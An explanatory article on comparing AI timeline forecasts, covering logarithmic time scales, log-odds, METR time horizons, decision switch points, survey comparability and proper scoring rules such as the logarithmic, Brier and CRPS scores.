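# When AI timeline forecasts look close on a logarithmic scale but call for different safety decisions

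## AI timeline forecasts and the logarithmic scale

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability or effect on the world. People who plan safety research, legislation or company policy use timelines to judge how long they have, but published timelines disagree widely. In April 2025, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) reported that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything in two or three years, while the economist William Nordhaus still allowed for more than a hundred years.

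*AI Timelines*, a dialogue that Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote over three hours in November 2023, compares forecasts of how long it would take for AI systems to be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the AI company OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave 13, and Erdil, then at the research group Epoch, gave 40. These forecasts are now out of date. By late November 2026, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. But the 2023 forecasts still show how the choice of scale affects which forecasts look close. Cotra's forecast is 9 years longer than Kokotajlo's and 27 years shorter than Erdil's, so on a calendar it is much nearer to Kokotajlo's. On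 a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios, it is almost exactly in the middle, because it is 3.25 times Kokotajlo's and Erdil's is 3.1 times Cotra's.

The milestone is the event that a forecaster dates, and a full timeline is a probability distribution over those dates. Its median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened, and its 10th percentile is the date by which the chance is 10%. The choice of milestone matters a great deal. Cotra and colleagues also forecast when humanity or its descendants would consume a thousand times more energy than in 2023, and Erdil's median for that milestone was 2177. Percentiles can also describe a length of time. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* forecasts how long it will take to get from AI that can handle nine in ten knowledge-work jobs to AI that clearly outthinks the greatest human experts in nine fields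 out of ten. It gives a 25% chance of less than one year, 50% of less than four and 75% of less than ten, so the forecast's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles are one, four and ten years.

The log gap between two forecasts is the difference between the logarithms of their waiting times:

log gap = |log T₁ − log T₂| = |log (T₁/T₂)|

On a logarithmic scale, the gap between two forecasts depends only on the ratio of the waits they predict. Forecasts of two and four years are as far apart as forecasts of 20 and 40 years. In base ten, the gap between Kokotajlo's and Cotra's 2023 forecasts was 0.51, and the gap between Cotra's and Erdil's was 0.49.

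Because waiting times are measured from today, the log gap between two forecasts changes as time passes, even if neither date does. If all three had kept the dates they gave in 2023, their waits in November 2026 would have been 1, 10 and 37 years. Kokotajlo and Cotra would still have been nine years apart, but the ratio between their waits would have grown from 3.25 to 10.

### Why forecasters think in ratios

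One reason to plot timeline forecasts on a logarithmic scale is their range. A linear axis from two to a hundred years squeezes most of the interesting disagreement into its left end. Another reason is that individual forecasts have long right tails. Erdil's 2023 forecast had a median of 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of a wait over 75 years and a one-in-five chance of one over 175. The waits over 175 years alone contribute at least 35 years to the average, which is why forecasters tend to quote medians rather than averages.

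Kokotajlo's forecasts are also skewed toward later dates. In March 2026, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examined Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord expressed the 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile as waits of roughly 1, 4 and 25 years. That interval extends 3 years below the median and 21 above it, but it is much closer to even in ratios, with a factor of 4 below and about 6 above. Ord worries that almost everyone who hears "4 years" will take it to mean something like three to five.

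Ord also observed that the three curves from 2023 have the same kind of shape, "just stretched differently". This is the best argument for the logarithmic scale. If one forecaster's wait is k times another's at every percentile, then on a logarithmic axis the two curves have the same shape, with one shifted right by log k. The whole disagreement can then be described by a single number, the log gap. The 2023 curves were rough sketches, and their makers warned against trusting the tails, so the log gap describes their disagreement only approximately.

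Forecasters also use the logarithmic scale when they average timelines. In a later comment on the dialogue, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt placed his view about halfway between Cotra's and Kokotajlo's "in geometric mean". The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, which is their midpoint on a logarithmic scale. For 4 and 13 years, the geometric mean is 7.2 years, while the ordinary average is 8.5.

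It is less settled whether forecasters should also think about error in ratios. Cotra and colleagues argued over Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even after allowing for the law. Erdil said that he lengthens forecasts by multiplying them, and that adding a fixed number of years seemed "pretty bad" to him without a strong reason specific to the field. Kokotajlo's correction was closer to adding three years. He took the law to be the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a series of imagined steps will take. He thought it had no place in a forecast that extends a measured trend, just as nobody halves the slope of decades of steady improvement in computer chips to be safe. He did double his shortest scenarios, saying 2027 for a milestone he could easily picture in 2025, but adding 15 years to his median seemed very implausible to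 him.

If forecasts typically miss by a factor of two or three, then 4 years and 13 years are within ordinary error of each other and it is fair to call them close, but if forecasts typically miss by three years, the two are far apart. In the dialogue, Erdil gave the example of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who, by Erdil's second-hand account, predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain around 2010. If Cotra's median of about 2037 proved right, Moravec would have been off by 27 years, or a factor of about two. Cotra had said that Moravec was looking very good, but Erdil did not think an error of a factor of two deserved that. A three-year margin of error would not cover such a miss, although this is a single, hypothetical case.

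More recent evidence covers much shorter time spans. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that most people had expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the main exception, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Their error could be described as a factor of up to three or as a delay of up to one year, and the record is too short to show which description is better.

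### Years, odds and inputs

People discussing AI timelines take logarithms of two other quantities besides years remaining, and they switch between these quantities without saying so.

One is the odds that a milestone will arrive by a given date. If the probability is p, the odds are p/(1 − p) and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. The scale suits evidence, because by Bayes' rule a new observation multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, whatever they were before, and so moves the log-odds by a fixed amount. The 2023 participants put numbers on "AGI by 2027" before working through how a sequence of events would change their minds (AGI, artificial general intelligence, was a term whose vagueness both Cotra and Erdil complained about). Their starting points were again almost evenly spaced:

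| Forecaster, 2023 | Median wait (years) | Log₁₀ of wait | Chance of AGI by 2027 | Log-odds (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 | 0.60 | 50% | 0 |
| Cotra | 13 | 1.11 | 20% | −1.39 |
| Erdil | 40 | 1.60 | 6% | −2.75 |

Each step down the last column divides the odds by about four. Cotra made the point about evidence herself when she compared her 25% chance of Kokotajlo's scenario with his 50%. She called the difference "literally one bit of evidence", easy to find somewhere and hard to argue about. It is a little more than one bit, because one bit doubles the odds, which would raise 25% only to 40%. Reaching 50% takes evidence three times as likely if the scenario is true as if it is false. Still, a modest difference in how two people read the same facts can double a probability.

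The two scales measure different things, even though both columns are evenly spaced. Another forecaster could share Cotra's median of 13 years but be very sure of it, and give AGI by 2027 a 1% chance. The log gap between their median waiting times would be zero, but Cotra's odds on early arrival would be about 25 times higher. Anyone deciding whether to prepare for early arrival would care about the difference in odds.

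The remaining scale applies to the inputs and measurements used in forecasts, such as computing power or the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system can complete. These quantities grow roughly exponentially, so forecasters count them in doublings or orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In 2023 Kokotajlo said that his estimate of the computing power needed for training was centred "a few" orders of magnitude below Cotra's. While an input grows exponentially, it takes a fixed amount of time to grow by any given factor, even a factor of a thousand. Commenting later on the dialogue, Kokotajlo recalled that task length had been doubling roughly every 200 days. At that rate, a tenfold disagreement about the task length required corresponds to a difference of about 660 days.

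A worked case makes the conversion clearer. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Their simple model tracks coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds those engineers up, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20, which give

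5 × log₂ ((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months.

In the median case of the group's fuller model, the requirement is 32. With that number, the simple formula gives a wait of 25 months, so raising the requirement by 60% adds less than four months. The group also derived a doubling time of 3.6 months from surveys of Anthropic's staff, which shortens the original wait from 21 months to 15. This faster rate shortens every wait in the model by the same proportion, however high the requirement. Changing the requirement therefore adds or subtracts time, while changing the rate multiplies the whole wait. Two people who say only that they are "close on a log scale" could have either kind of disagreement.

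The conversion also becomes unreliable when the growth rate is about to change. Cotra expected spending on training runs to rise quickly for three or four years and then slow as companies reached the limits of data centres and chip factories. If so, a small difference in the computing power required can determine whether the milestone arrives before the slowdown or well after it. Oliver Habryka, who hosted the dialogue, remarked that Cotra's timelines were sensitive to such small changes.

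### When the same ratio changes a choice

These scales aren't enough to decide what to do, because that also depends on the options, what they cost and how long they take. Suppose, for example, that a tenant can rent a washing machine for $200 a year or buy one for $800 and leave it behind on moving out. Nobody knows how long the tenancy will last.

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. A tenant who thinks a stay of one year and a stay of nine years are equally likely has an expected rental bill of (200 + 1,800)/2 = $1,000, and should buy. The switch point is the value at which the best choice changes, which here is an expected stay of four years.

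Suppose pairs of flatmates disagree by a factor of three about how long they will stay. That is a log gap of 0.48, nearly the gap between neighbouring forecasters in 2023. If one expects to stay one year and the other three, both should rent. If they expect nine and 27 years, both should buy, even though their estimates are 18 years apart. Only the pair who expect three and nine years should make different choices, because the point at which buying becomes better than renting lies between their estimates.

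Regret measures how much that argument is worth. It is the expected value lost, by one person's forecast, if they act on the other's. By the forecast of the flatmate who expects nine years, renting wastes $1,000. By the forecast of the one who expects three, buying wastes $200. The log gap is the same from both sides and the regret is five times larger from one of them. (Regret here is only a measure of what a disagreement costs. As a rule for choosing, Ord counts it among the common errors: the summary of Rob Wiblin's interview with him, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), lists picking the plan that minimises regret over the one that maximises impact.)

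AI safety work also has switch points, because whether a project finishes in time depends on the number of years left, not on the ratio between forecasts. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from planning to real influence. By the 2023 medians, a book begun that year would have come too late under Kokotajlo's forecast but in good time under Cotra's and Erdil's, even though Cotra's was midway between the other two on the logarithmic scale. Medians alone are a crude guide, since Cotra also gave about a 25% chance of arrival within three or four years, and a book that might come too late can still be worth writing.

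A gap of this size also leaves some choices unchanged. In November 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion yielding AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. Patel reports that they agreed that the difference was not huge and that the world needs a sensible plan on either number. They may well be right about the need for a plan, but they could still differ on which research projects to choose, when a new law should take effect or how fast an AI company should move. For each decision, that depends on whether the point at which the best choice changes falls between their forecasts, and on how much each would lose by acting on the other's forecast.

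## Making two forecasts comparable

Two forecasts must predict the same event, assume the same conditions and count from the same date before anyone can tell whether a switch point falls between them. Both must also show how likely early and late arrival are, which a median does not. Published timelines often fail to meet one of these requirements, so forecasters can seem to disagree when they actually agree, or the reverse.

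### The same milestone

Two surveys from the first half of 2026 appear to differ by 17 years. In February, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment) named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. Their median answer was 2033. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to its standing panel. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives a median of 2050 for AI experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Counted from 2026, the AI experts' median wait is more than three times as long as the safety leaders'.

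The two groups had different events in mind, though both went by the name of AGI:

| | Safety leaders | Forecasting Research Institute panel |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy, including physical ones | Every mainly non-physical occupation, and at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile |
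| Cost | Cheaper than human workers | Up to five times the cost of human labour |
| Arrives when | Such machines could be built | A system is on sale and most panelists agree that AGI exists |

Some of these differences should have made the safety leaders' date the later one. Their definition includes manual work, and one of them said that asking only about computer jobs would have made the answer one to three years earlier. The panel's definition is stricter in other ways because it covers every office occupation and requires a product on the market. It also requires a vote, which could come long after the technology. Toby Ord mentions in the Forethought essay that a February 2026 article in *Nature* had already argued that existing AI should count as AGI. Ord would use a stricter definition, and a panel could be divided in the same way for years.

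Wording can shift a date by much more than the 17 years between the two 2026 surveys. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap four times as large. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, attribute the later date to a requirement for economic deployment as well as capability. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, argues instead that occupations are just bundles of tasks, so the respondents may not have thought the questions through.

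Selection could matter about as much. The 59 safety leaders were attending a summit on existential risk, and people who think AGI is generations away have less reason to build a career in AI safety. 80,000 Hours lists two groups of skilled forecasters whose dates differed widely even though they used the same definition of AGI. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s. In 2023, Samotsvety, a forecasting group much more engaged with AI, gave a 25% chance by about 2029, nearly two decades earlier. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and shortened many people's forecasts, so selection probably explains only part of the gap.

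Either the definitions or the selection of respondents could therefore explain the whole gap between the safety leaders and the panel. To determine how much of the 17 years comes from each, researchers would have to ask both groups both questions.

Forecasts can also appear to agree when they describe different milestones. In February 2026, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus gave a median of 2033 for AGI, the same year as the safety leaders. Metaculus's definition requires general robotic abilities but not the ability to carry out long projects or produce new scientific insights. 80,000 Hours points out that an AI could meet this definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

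Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI in common use and separate three stages that forecasters often treat as one: the first time a capable system exists, its use in widespread products, and measurable effects on the economy or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different stages. When American factories adopted electricity, sector-wide productivity gains took two to four decades to follow, although software can spread much faster.

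According to the review, differing definitions explain some of the disagreement but not all of it. People with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, still reach very different views. Language models mostly drafted the review, and human researchers checked it. It synthesises existing work and adds no new data on this point, but the February survey supports its conclusion. All 59 safety leaders answered under one definition, and their dates for a 50% chance still ranged from 2027 to 2045.

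### The same conditions

Many forecasts leave out some possible futures. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, states in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast of what will actually happen has to allow for new laws, voluntary pauses and a collapse in investment. If C is the condition, the two kinds of forecast are related by

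P(by t) = P(C) × P(by t, given C) + P(not C) × P(by t, given not C).

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 if nobody deliberately slows AI down, and sees a 40% chance of a slowdown that would rule out arrival by then. Her overall chance is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, so a colleague whose overall forecast is 30% may agree with her about everything. If the colleague's overall forecast were 50%, with the same chance of a slowdown, the two would seem to agree, but the colleague would have to think AGI by 2030 about 83% likely without a slowdown.

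Which version to use depends on the decision. A government considering a slowdown needs to know what would happen without one, while a student choosing a five-year project needs the overall chance.

The panel's dates are conditional too. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median arrival year is 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and a straight line between the last two crosses 50% at around 2057. This is approximate, because multiplying the medians from two separate questions need not give the median overall forecast. The safety leaders' question had no such condition, so the correction widens the gap between the two surveys from 17 years to about 24.

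### The same starting date

As with the 2023 forecasts, the log gap between any two fixed dates grows as time passes. Suppose one forecast names the start of 2028 and another the start of 2040. At the start of 2024 the waits were 4 and 16 years, a ratio of 4. At the start of 2027 they will be 1 and 13 years, a ratio of 13, though nobody has changed their mind. For dates T₁ and T₂, the ratio at time t is

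(T₂ − t)/(T₁ − t),

which grows without limit as the earlier date approaches.

A consistent forecaster's median date moves later as time passes, even if the only news is that the milestone has not arrived. Ord divides Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for expert-level AI into American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. If January 2029 comes without such an AI, the 28% drops out and the other shares scale up to total 100%. The next term would then have 35/72, or 49%, which puts the median at about January 2033 instead of 2030. The median wait in 2029 would still be four years, as it was in early 2026.

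When a forecast has a tail this long, its ratio to another forecast need not grow sharply as the original median date approaches. If the ratio does grow sharply, the earlier forecast may no longer reflect anyone's opinion.

Forecasts also change as people learn more, so the two being compared must have been published at the same time. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) revised their forecasts for the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In the three months to April 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Comparing Kokotajlo's old median with Lifland's new one gives a gap of less than a year, although their new medians are two years apart.

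### Whole distributions

By August 2026, the three members of the group had each given a full distribution for the Automated Coder. The milestone, the conditions and the starting date were all the same, so what remains is real disagreement:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
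| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Counted from August 2026, Lifland's forecast wait is twice Kokotajlo's at the 10th percentile, 2.7 times at the median and 12 times at the 90th, so no single gap on a log scale describes the difference. Kokotajlo and Halstead agree if a decision depends on arrival by January 2027, but they disagree widely if it depends on whether human programmers will still be indispensable in 2045.

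The opposite mistake is to treat distant medians as incompatible views. Ord observes that the 2023 distributions from Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil overlap a great deal, despite medians of 4, 13 and 40 years, and suggests that one could do a lot worse than simply averaging the three curves. How much two forecasts overlap depends on their breadth as well as on their medians. If the logarithms of both waiting times follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, and one median is k times the other, the share of probability that the forecasts have in common is

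overlap = 2Φ(−ln k / 2σ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

If both forecasts are as broad as Kokotajlo's from early 2026, which had an 80% interval of about 1 to 25 years, σ is about 1.26. Forecasts with medians of 4 and 13 years then overlap by 64%, and those with medians of 4 and 40 years overlap by 36%. If both forecasters were much more confident, with σ at 0.3, the 4-year forecast would have an 80% interval of only 2.7 to 5.9 years, and its overlap with the 13-year forecast would fall to 5%.

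The width of the curves matters for plans. Forecasters with medians of 4 and 13 years disagree most about a project that takes 7.2 years, the geometric mean of the two. With the broad curves, one forecaster gives the milestone a 68% chance of arriving before the project ends, and the other gives it 32%. With the narrow curves, the chances are about 97% and 3%. The log gap between the medians is 0.51 in both cases.

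Ord suspects that much of the public argument comes from people describing different parts of the same curve. Ord's own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Transformative AI here loosely means an AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. Someone with that forecast can truthfully say both that AI might transform the world within a few years and that it is more likely to take 10 to 20 years.

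A published range may describe one person's uncertainty or the spread of opinion in a group. The middle half of the safety leaders gave dates between 2031 and 2036 for a 50% chance of AGI. That range measures disagreement among them, and each of them could be much less certain than it suggests. The panel's 2039 and 2065 are dates for a 25% and a 75% chance, so they describe uncertainty about when the event will happen. A fairer comparison uses the 25% dates from both surveys. The safety leaders' median was 2030, and the panel's was 2039, or about 2042 without the condition. The gap is therefore 9 to 12 years, about half the gap between the 50% dates.

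### From required ability to dates

Forecasters' disagreements about dates often come from disagreements about how capable an AI must be. Many forecasters express this requirement as a time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and their typical time on a task becomes its length. AI agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the AI works alone, since agents usually finish the tasks they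 can do several times faster than people.

The conversion into time works as it did for coding uplift. If the horizon doubles every d months, lowering the requirement from R₁ to R₂ brings the date forward by

d × log₂(R₁/R₂) months.

In the April 2026 update, Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human labour to one, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Kokotajlo also thought that the horizon was doubling every four months, so this two-year reduction brings his forecast forward by only 4 × log₂ 3 months, or just over six months.

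He had previously put the doubling time at 5.5 months, and that revision mattered more. The table below shows why. It is based on a 2,000-hour working year and a starting 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, which the Forecasting Research Institute gave as the best measurement on 20 April 2026.

| Growth of the horizon | Months to a one-year horizon | Months to a three-year horizon | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
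| Doubles every 7 months | 73 | 84 | 11 |
| Doubles every 5.5 months | 57 | 66 | 9 |
| Doubles every 4 months | 42 | 48 | 6 |
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 37 | 43 | 6 |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less than the last | 27 | 29 | 2 |

Kokotajlo's two revisions together cut the wait in this simple model from 66 months to 42. The faster doubling accounts for 16 to 18 months of that 24-month reduction, depending on which revision comes first. His actual median moved by only about a year and a half, because the group's full model is more complicated than a steady extrapolation.

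The seven-month doubling time is the average from 2019 to 2025, while the 3.6-month figure is more recent. METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing those results, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models still fall short of people on open-ended work that calls for judgment.

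The doubling times in the last row of the table, unlike those in the other rows, have a finite sum of 4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 40 months, so the horizon passes every finite length within 40 months. Two forecasters who require horizons of one year and a thousand years would give dates at most 13 months apart, compared with 40 months if the horizon doubled steadily every four months. With acceleration, even a huge disagreement about the required ability can have little effect on the forecast date.

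The data make it hard to tell which kind of growth is under way. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, whose doublings get faster. A later reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months if growth is exponential, but its main finding is that the data can't settle which trajectory is right. The AI Futures Project regards this as a serious weakness of forecasts that rely on the time horizon. It also doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. In August it added forecasts based on coding uplift and on company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates.

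Error in measuring the current horizon can shift a forecast more than a change in the required horizon does. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or nearly 15 months at four months per doubling. Forecasts also depend on the success rate required. In spring 2026 the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon 1.5 hours, a gap of about three doublings. Two people who both require "a one-year horizon" but have different success rates in mind could therefore have forecasts a year apart without noticing.

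The growth rate seems more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Systematic errors could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about five months of growth, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Equal ratios on this scale can represent unequal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time, which supports the conversion for longer tasks. But only 31 tasks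 in METR's early-2026 suite take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and a one-year requirement lies far beyond them.

The choice of tasks may make the largest difference. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If those ratios stayed constant, they would mean a delay of 20 or 21 months at four months per doubling. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the delay will be longer for higher required horizons, and forecasts based on METR's tasks will differ more from those based on company data, even if both require the same horizon.

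## Measuring the disagreement with scoring rules

Scoring rules help show which of two forecasts is better and how much someone could lose by acting on the wrong one. The overlap between the forecasts shows only how much they differ. A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast against what happened. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

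Many natural-looking rules fail this test. Suppose a rule awards p points if an event happens and 1 − p if it doesn't, where p is the stated probability. Someone who believes the chance is 60% expects 0.4 + 0.2p points, so they do best by stating 100%. A proper rule removes that incentive. It also measures how much two forecasters disagree before the outcome is known, by showing how many points each expects to outscore the other by.

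### Three proper scoring rules

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability p that a forecast gave to what happened:

logarithmic score = −log₂ p

Its unit is the bit, and lower is better. For a forecast over dates, p is the probability density at the actual date. The Brier score applies to yes-or-no events:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability of the event, and y is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is again better.

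AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and domain experts had given it 8.6%. Their logarithmic scores are 5.4 and 3.5 bits, and their Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84. If the superforecasters had said 0.1% instead, their Brier score would barely have changed, but their logarithmic score would have risen to 10 bits.

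The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades a whole distribution of dates. If F(t) is the forecast chance of arrival by time t, and T is the actual arrival time, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[t ≥ T])² dt,

where the bracketed term is 0 before arrival and 1 afterwards. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to a wait of exactly two years and 50% to a wait of exactly ten, and the milestone arrives after four. From year 2 to year 10 the forecaster's F is 0.5 when it should be 0 or 1, so the score is 0.5² × 8 = 2 years. For a forecast that names a single date with certainty, the CRPS is just the number of years by which it misses.

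The forecaster in this example assigned zero probability to a wait of four years, so the logarithmic score would be infinite. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes that the CRPS stays finite in such cases, which makes it less sensitive to an occasional bad miss but can also make it lenient. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, objects that a forecast gets its best CRPS when the outcome equals its median, even if the forecaster thought that value impossible. This objection is weaker for AI timelines, because a forecast that misses by one year is usually more useful for planning than one that misses by twenty.

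Proper rules can also rank the same two forecasters differently if neither is perfect. Du considers two forecasters whose bell curves are centred correctly, but one curve is too wide and the other is too narrow by the same factor. If that factor is two, the forecaster who is too unsure does better by 0.7 bits on average under the logarithmic score, while the one who is too sure does slightly better under the CRPS. Anyone who calls one timeline "more accurate" than another should therefore say which rule they used.

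### Logarithms of probability and logarithms of time

The logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to the outcome, is easy to confuse with a logarithmic time axis, which shows the logarithm of the time until the event. Changing the axis doesn't affect which forecaster has the better logarithmic score, because it multiplies both forecasters' probability densities at the actual date by the same factor. But it can change which forecaster has the better continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

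The table below shows this for two lognormal forecasts, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. Their medians are 4 and 13 years, and in both the natural logarithm of the wait has a standard deviation σ of 1. The milestone arrives after 8 years.

| Score (lower is better) | Median of 4 years | Median of 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS in years | 2.25 | 4.35 |
| CRPS in natural log of years | 0.42 | 0.33 |
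| Logarithmic score, density per year | 4.67 bits | 4.50 bits |
| Logarithmic score, density per unit of log time | 1.67 bits | 1.50 bits |

The 13-year forecast beats the other by 0.18 bits on the log score, whether time is measured in years or log years, but it wins on CRPS only in log time. For any arrival between 7.2 and about 10.4 years, the two versions of the CRPS rank the forecasts differently. The 13-year forecast is spread over far more calendar years, with an average wait of 21 years, and the CRPS in years penalises that spread.

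Epidemiologists face the same choice because infections also grow exponentially. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) scored seven models' forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations, first as ordinary counts and then after taking logarithms. On ordinary counts, models were penalized most for predicting a continued rise after a peak, when the numbers were large. Taking logarithms reduced that penalty and increased the penalty for missing the start of a rise. Rankings on any single forecast mostly stayed the same, but average scores over many forecasts changed considerably. The combined forecast of all the teams scored best on both scales.

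A short wait in a timeline forecast corresponds to a low case count. When errors are measured in years, the longest waits dominate any average, but in log time a miss by a factor of two counts the same whether the wait was two years or 40. Measuring in log time also reduces the penalty for forecasters who tend to predict late arrival. If the true wait is eight years, forecasts of four and 16 years are both off by a factor of two, but the later forecast's error in years is twice as large.

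Scoring on log time penalizes small errors about short waits too heavily. Predicting one week for something that takes a month counts as about as bad as predicting 10 years for something that takes 40. Bosse and colleagues handle small counts by adding a constant before taking logarithms. Adding six months to every wait would shrink the first error to about 12% and leave the second at nearly a factor of four. Bosse and colleagues also warn that the logarithm must be taken before scoring. Taking the logarithm of the scores instead gives an improper rule, which rewarded overconfidence in their simulation.

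### Scores as averages over decisions

A proper score can also be read as a measure of how well a forecast would have guided decisions. Suppose a precaution costs a fraction θ of the loss it would prevent. Someone who trusts a forecast should act if the event's forecast probability p is above the switch point θ, and wait otherwise. Compared with someone who knew the future, they lose θ if they act and the event doesn't come, or 1 − θ if they wait and it does.

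Under some technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of these losses over all values of θ. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, credit this result to earlier work, including a 1989 paper by Schervish, and extend it to other kinds of forecast. The Brier score weights all switch points equally. The logarithmic score weights them by 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is much larger near 0 and 1. That suits precautions that are much less burdensome than the disaster they might prevent.

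This explains why the two scores gave such different results for the Olympiad forecasts. The forecasts would have led to different actions only where θ was between 2.3% and 8.6%. Someone whose precaution cost 5% of the loss would have taken it if they had used the experts' forecast, but not if they had used the superforecasters'. If the precaution had cost half the loss, they would not have taken it under either forecast.

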